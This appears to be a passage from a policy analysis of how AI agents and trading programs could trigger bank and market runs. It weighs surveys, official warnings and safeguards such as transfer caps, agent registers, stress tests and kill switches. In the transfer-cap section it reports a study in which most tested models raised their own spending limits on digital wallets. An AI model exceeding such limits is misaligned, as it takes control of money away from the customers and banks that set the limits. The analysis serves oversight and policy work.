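Investors' beliefs are harder to observe than the terms of a policy, but option prices give some evidence of them. Haddad and colleagues applied their method to the ECB's announcements, using options on European shares because there were no suitable options on Italian or Spanish bonds. Extra support expected in bad outcomes explained 9% of the market's reaction to Draghi's speech of 26 July, but 37% of the reaction on 2 August, when he announced a possible programme. A concrete plan seems to have convinced investors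 that the ECB would do more if things got worse. Even so, the speech alone had moved two-year bond yields a long way.

Across nine other announcements in the same study, from the US bank rescue of 2008 to Japanese share purchases in 2013 and later Fed programmes, this share ranged from 2% to 46%. The 53% for corporate bonds in March 2020 is therefore unusually high. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember promises that worked without any purchases, and a promise that fails usually leads to a large purchase or a collapse.

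The effect of expected intervention also depends on whether agents can wait. A guarantee gives a depositor who fears a run a reason to stay, but it doesn't help a company that needs its deposit for payroll. Many sellers in the Treasury market in March 2020 may also have needed cash right away.

### What would have to hold for programs

The studies of prices and flows don't separate orders that people chose from orders that programs chose. Applying their results to automated agents requires several further assumptions.

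A promise of support can steady a program's trading only if the program takes the promise into account. A program that follows only prices would have detected the 7% jump in corporate bonds but not the statement that caused it, so it could have reacted only after other investors bought. A program that reads text would have had to estimate the value of "whatever it takes", which came with no amount or plan. Investors in 2012 knew that the ECB can create as many euros as it wants, and a language model probably has this information too. But copies of one model could all misjudge such a vague statement in the same way.

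The program's rules must also allow it to respond to expected intervention. The portfolio insurers of 1987, for example, followed formulas that did not take promised support into account.

A guarantee like the one that worked in 2023 might come too late if programs could make payments at any hour. The authorities prepared that guarantee over a weekend, when the Fed's main payment system, Fedwire, was closed and large deposits could hardly move until Monday.

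Reacting to an expected gate requires less of a program. It can read a published liquidity figure, estimate the loss from being unable to withdraw, and compare that with the small return from staying another day, without judging anyone's intentions. Programs that used similar estimates would tend to withdraw when liquidity was the same distance from the threshold. A program that had learned only from its own payoffs, none of which involved a gate, would not withdraw early. Similarly, the prospect of China's trading halts would change the behavior only of programs that had been given the limits or had learned how markets behave near them.

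Past intervention also changes the data that programs learn from. Before April 2020, investors' fear of a crash in corporate bonds, as measured by option prices, rose and fell with their fear of a crash in stocks. A one-unit rise in the stock measure went with a rise of 0.59 in the bond measure. Haddad and colleagues find that this link then disappeared, which they interpret as a belief that the Fed would step in again. A program trained on the later data could treat corporate bonds as safe in a stock market crash without estimating what the Fed will do. If the Fed then let bond prices fall, the program would seem to have misjudged companies, when its error was actually about how the Fed would act.

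Researchers could test some of this with records that show which orders an algorithm generated. European rules already require trading firms to keep such records. Researchers could compare how quickly algorithms and people sell as a halt approaches, and how quickly each stops selling after an authority promises support, within the same market on the same day.

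## Surveys, official assessments and proposed safeguards

How soon automated runs could happen depends on how much money programs can move without a person's approval. The available surveys cover how many firms use AI agents and how much freedom those agents have, but they don't measure that amount.

### What firms let their agents do

In 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, ran their fourth survey of AI use (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2026). According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the mix of firms and the questions had changed. The detailed figures come from 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire.

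Among those firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments.

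Two percent of 105 firms is about two firms, and which two matters a great deal because AI systems are concentrated in a few firms. The ten respondents with the most AI systems ran 62% of all the systems that firms rated as highly important, so the number of firms is a poor guide to how much money is involved. The data are also self-reported.

A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, seems to contradict the UK figures. According to CIO Dive's summary, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, which comes to 58% of all firms. The most likely explanation is that "autonomy" there includes agents that act within restrictions, and many UK firms also have such agents.

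凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relaying a Financial Times story, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve said in November that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). But these statements concern recent AI systems. Rule-based programs have placed orders without approval for decades, and the one that sold 75,000 futures contracts in May 2010 would not count as an AI agent in any of these surveys.

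### Programs that act for customers

Surveys of firms also miss the programs in Barr's warning about bank runs, because those programs belong to customers. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten*, citing the analysis firm Chainalysis, reports that AI systems have already made more than 138 million payments over x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Most were tiny amounts for computing power or access to AI models. Spending a few cents is very different from withdrawing a customer's savings, so these payments are weak evidence that such runs are close. However, the FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts that consumer tools will develop into agents that carry out financial tasks for people.

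Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons to doubt that an agent will soon sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks. The run model gives a rough idea of how much inertia helps. Suppose programs control a share µ of a bank's deposits and everybody else stays whatever happens. At most µ can leave, so by the same reasoning as before the threshold becomes (c/b)µ. If c/b = 0.5 and programs control 5% of deposits, a run brings down only banks that can't withstand losing 2.5% of their deposits.

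What matters, however, is the share of deposits that programs control at a particular bank, which could be far above the national average. If an online bank attracted programs seeking higher rates, they might control 60% of its deposits, and its threshold would be 0.3. Household inertia also offers little protection against runs by large depositors, like those of March 2023, because a company can give a program access to its accounts without waiting for consumers to adopt such programs.

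### Official warnings

In the Fed's survey of market contacts, published on 13 November 2026, 87% of the contacts named AI as a risk to financial stability, CNA reports. The worries CNA lists are cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies, and disappointing AI earnings that drag down share prices, so the figure is not evidence about agents. Such percentages can also be based on few people. New York Fed staff questioned 23 contacts for an earlier edition, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, and 87% of a group that size would be 20 people.

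Three days later, Barr gave *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), his fourth speech entirely about AI in a year. He described faster bank runs and traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. EconoTimes reports his concern that a flaw shared by those models, or manipulated inputs, could disrupt markets more widely, which would be a case of correlated error.

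The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, states that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. Its summary connects this mainly with cyberattacks, operational failures and dependence on the same suppliers. Business Quarter describes a passage closer to the run models, in which agents move deposits and investments faster and leave firms and regulators less time to respond. The Bank's committee noted that this could happen even if every agent worked as intended. It also judged that agents were still used only to a limited extent in systemically important functions.

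The measurements in these assessments are reassuring. The alarming parts are judgements about what would happen if use spread, and the models and simulations support some of them. But a survey every two years could easily miss a rapid change. In its reply to a parliamentary inquiry, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England said it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly".

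### Leaving for a better rate

Barr says an assistant might move a customer's deposit to get a better rate elsewhere or because the customer's bank shows signs of trouble, and these two reasons lead to quite different problems.

If a customer's bank pays 1% and a rival pays 4%, moving $10,000 earns an extra $300 a year whatever the other customers do, so there is no strategic complementarity. The first bank can keep its depositors by paying more, though this will reduce its profits. Deposit insurance doesn't slow this movement, because an insured depositor gains the same $300.

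Rate-seeking can nevertheless make a bank vulnerable to a run. If a bank can withstand the loss of 60% of its deposits and 25% move to a rival, it can then lose only another 35 out of the remaining 75, so its resilience falls from 0.6 to about 0.47. That is below the threshold of 0.5 in the basic game with private signals, so the remaining depositors run, even though those who left first wanted a better rate and were not afraid. A program that tracks only the bank's falling deposits would also have trouble telling whether customers were leaving for interest or from fear.

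The sceptics have good reason to expect customer inertia to let banks keep cheap deposits for some time. But assistants are most useful for overcoming this kind of inertia, because the saving is certain and the customer doesn't have to do anything. The first large outflows caused by assistants will therefore probably be ordinary competition, and it would be a mistake to count them as runs.

### What exists and what is only proposed

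| Safeguard | What it is meant to address | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on an agent's permission | Unauthorised transfers; speed, if a person must approve | Some firms restrict outside agents; the FCA plans a wider framework |
| Registers of AI use | Unknown reliance on the same models | EU firms must register technology contracts; the UK surveys firms every two years |
| AI-specific stress tests | Unknown reactions of programs to each other | UK Treasury Committee request; simulations under way |
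| Kill switches | Programs that keep trading when they should stop | Required for algorithmic trading in the EU |
| Authorities' own AI systems | Slow detection and response | Regulators use AI, though crisis response is mostly a proposal |
| Direct links to private systems | Ignorance of how firms would respond | Proposed |
| Reports of AI failures and near-misses | Lack of data | The FCA has announced an extension of its incident rules |

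### Checking permission and limiting transfers

According to Infobae, Barr wants banks to authenticate agents strictly, verify the customer's consent to each action, and put technical limits on what an agent can do. Authentication deals with fraud, but it doesn't prevent a run by legitimate assistants, because they would pass every check.

Requiring customers to consent to each transfer would slow a run, because some wouldn't answer in time, and it would lower the threshold as a gate already in force does. But the requests could also spread alarm. If many assistants notice the same bad news and ask within the same minute for permission to move money out of the bank, each customer learns the news and can guess that others have too, so the requests become close to a public signal.

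Customers may also approve requests without reading them, or choose services that need permission only once. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that requiring a person to be involved in every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms raised similar doubts at meetings in late 2025, and that several participants preferred testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system could do.

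A daily cap on how much an agent can transfer would slow a bank run. With a cap of 10% of the original balance, a run that might have taken minutes would take ten days, giving the authorities time to act. The cap would also give agents a reason to start withdrawing earlier, because they could no longer wait for clear signs of trouble and then withdraw everything at once. Banks would have to enforce the cap on their own systems, since researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that most of the models they tested could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets.

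Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. This protects those institutions, but customers who want to use an agent will move to banks that allow it, and those banks will then hold the deposits most likely to be withdrawn quickly.

It is still unsettled who pays when an assistant makes a costly transfer, and the answer could affect runs. Suppose the assistant's provider had to compensate customers for deposits lost in a bank failure but not for interest lost by leaving a sound bank. The provider would design the assistant to leave early, so a rule that appears to protect consumers would make sound banks more fragile. In the basic game, an assistant that gives double weight to the loss from staying at a failed bank stays only if the bank's probability of survival is at least two thirds, rather than one half.

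### Finding out which programs are alike

An authority could use a register of AI use to see which firms rely on the same model, and so where one error might spread. The UK survey provides some of this information. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms consider highly important. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models account for 54% of the reported supply relationships for models, and the three largest cloud suppliers account for 79% of those for cloud computing. The cloud figure is mostly relevant to outages, in which programs fail at the same time. Similar decisions by programs matter more for a run, but the 54% includes models that only help write code or answer customers.

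In the EU, financial firms have had to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers since January 2025. A list of contracts doesn't show what an agent may do with money or what instructions it has. Firms using the same model can give it opposite instructions, and different models may react alike if they were trained on the same data.

Many firms couldn't reliably fill in a more detailed register. Only 24% of the UK firms claimed a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. A register of firms would also leave out customers' assistants unless the assistants' providers had to report. Even a complete register would help only with shared errors, not with self-fulfilling runs.

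### Stress tests in which programs react

The House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the UK authorities for stress tests designed for AI, which would estimate what would happen to firms in a bad scenario. The Bank of England replied that its Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers.

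Testing each firm separately can miss a run. Suppose that after some bad news, people withdraw 12% of a bank's deposits. Another 60% belongs to three groups of programs, with 20% each. Group A withdraws its share once 10% of deposits have gone, group B once 30% have gone, and group C once 50% have gone. A supervisor who asks each firm what its program would do if 12% had gone, and adds up the answers, finds that only group A would withdraw. The predicted total is 32%, so a bank that can withstand losing 50% passes. But A's withdrawal brings the total to 32%, which triggers B, and B's withdrawal brings it to 52%, which triggers C. The bank loses 72% of its deposits. If people had withdrawn 8% instead of 12%, none of the programs would have withdrawn anything.

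A useful test therefore has to ask each firm what its program would do at every level of withdrawals, or let the programs react to each other in a simulation, as Logos does. It should also specify what the programs can expect the authority to do. The results would not stay valid for long, because a new model version or even a new prompt could change how a program behaves. Anand and colleagues found that neutral wording alone made language models redeem less often.

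If a test found that programs would probably cause a run on a named bank, publishing the result could start that run.

### Switching programs off

Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. This works well against a single faulty program that floods a market with orders. It is much less suited to a run, when programs that are still buying need to continue, because a firm in trouble may stop its buying along with its selling. The New York Stock Exchange's restriction on index arbitrage in 1987 had the same drawback.

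A kill switch can have the same effect as joining a run. For example, ten firms might use programs that normally buy when prices dip but shut down after losing a certain amount. When one shuts down, prices fall further and the others come closer to their own limits. Each switch protects the firm that uses it, but together they remove buyers from the market. Khandani and Lo suspected that something similar happened in August 2007, when high-frequency funds apparently stopped trading.

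For deposits, a switch that stopped every assistant from withdrawing would in effect freeze the money of all customers except those who log in by hand. Assistants that expected the freeze would try to withdraw first, as investors do when a fund may restrict withdrawals. The switch would be safer if it only returned each decision to the customer, though this would send out the simultaneous requests described above.

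### Making the authority faster

Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to have AI systems that can analyse markets quickly and query private systems directly. Regulators already use AI, and CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, covers both this use and the rules they set. Their reasons for using it often have little to do with runs. The FCA, for example, justified investing in its own AI partly by citing the cost of financial crime, which it put at roughly £15 billion a year.

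Fast detection helps in a run only if support can start just as fast, so Danielsson and Uthemann combine it with triggered facilities. If the authority bought the same model as the firms it supervises, it might misread a crisis in the same way, just when an independent view was most valuable.

Direct links could supply the firm-by-firm answers that a stress test needs, from the programs currently in use. The authority could partly check whether firms had adjusted the answers to suit themselves by comparing them with what the programs later did in small disturbances. However, that may be a poor guide to what they would do in a run.

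### Rules for individual firms and problems of groups

UK regulators have not decided whether agents need new law. Breeden's June speech was the first signal that AI agents might need rules of their own, because existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Most firms at the Bank's meetings in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the FCA, told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the FCA was not asking for new powers for now, according to The Legal 500.

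The FCA plans a framework for what it calls agentic finance that will cover an agent's identity, its authority to act and who is accountable for it. It will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to serious AI failures and near-misses. Such reports could provide the first systematic evidence about runs by agents, for example if a transfer limit stopped thousands of assistants from moving their users' money out of one bank on the same morning.

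But the firms involved might not report that morning as a failure, because every assistant would have worked as intended. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has the same gap in its 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, which cover matters such as management oversight, testing and incidents within a firm. To catch a near-run, the reporting rule would need a condition based on the agents' combined behavior, such as an unusual number of them trying to make the same transfer within an hour.

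A tool could also contribute to a bank run without being able to move money. Rathi noted that tools giving general information, rather than individual recommendations, currently fall outside UK financial regulation. Permission checks would not catch a popular chatbot that told a million people on the same day that a particular bank looked weak, because the customers would make the transfers themselves.
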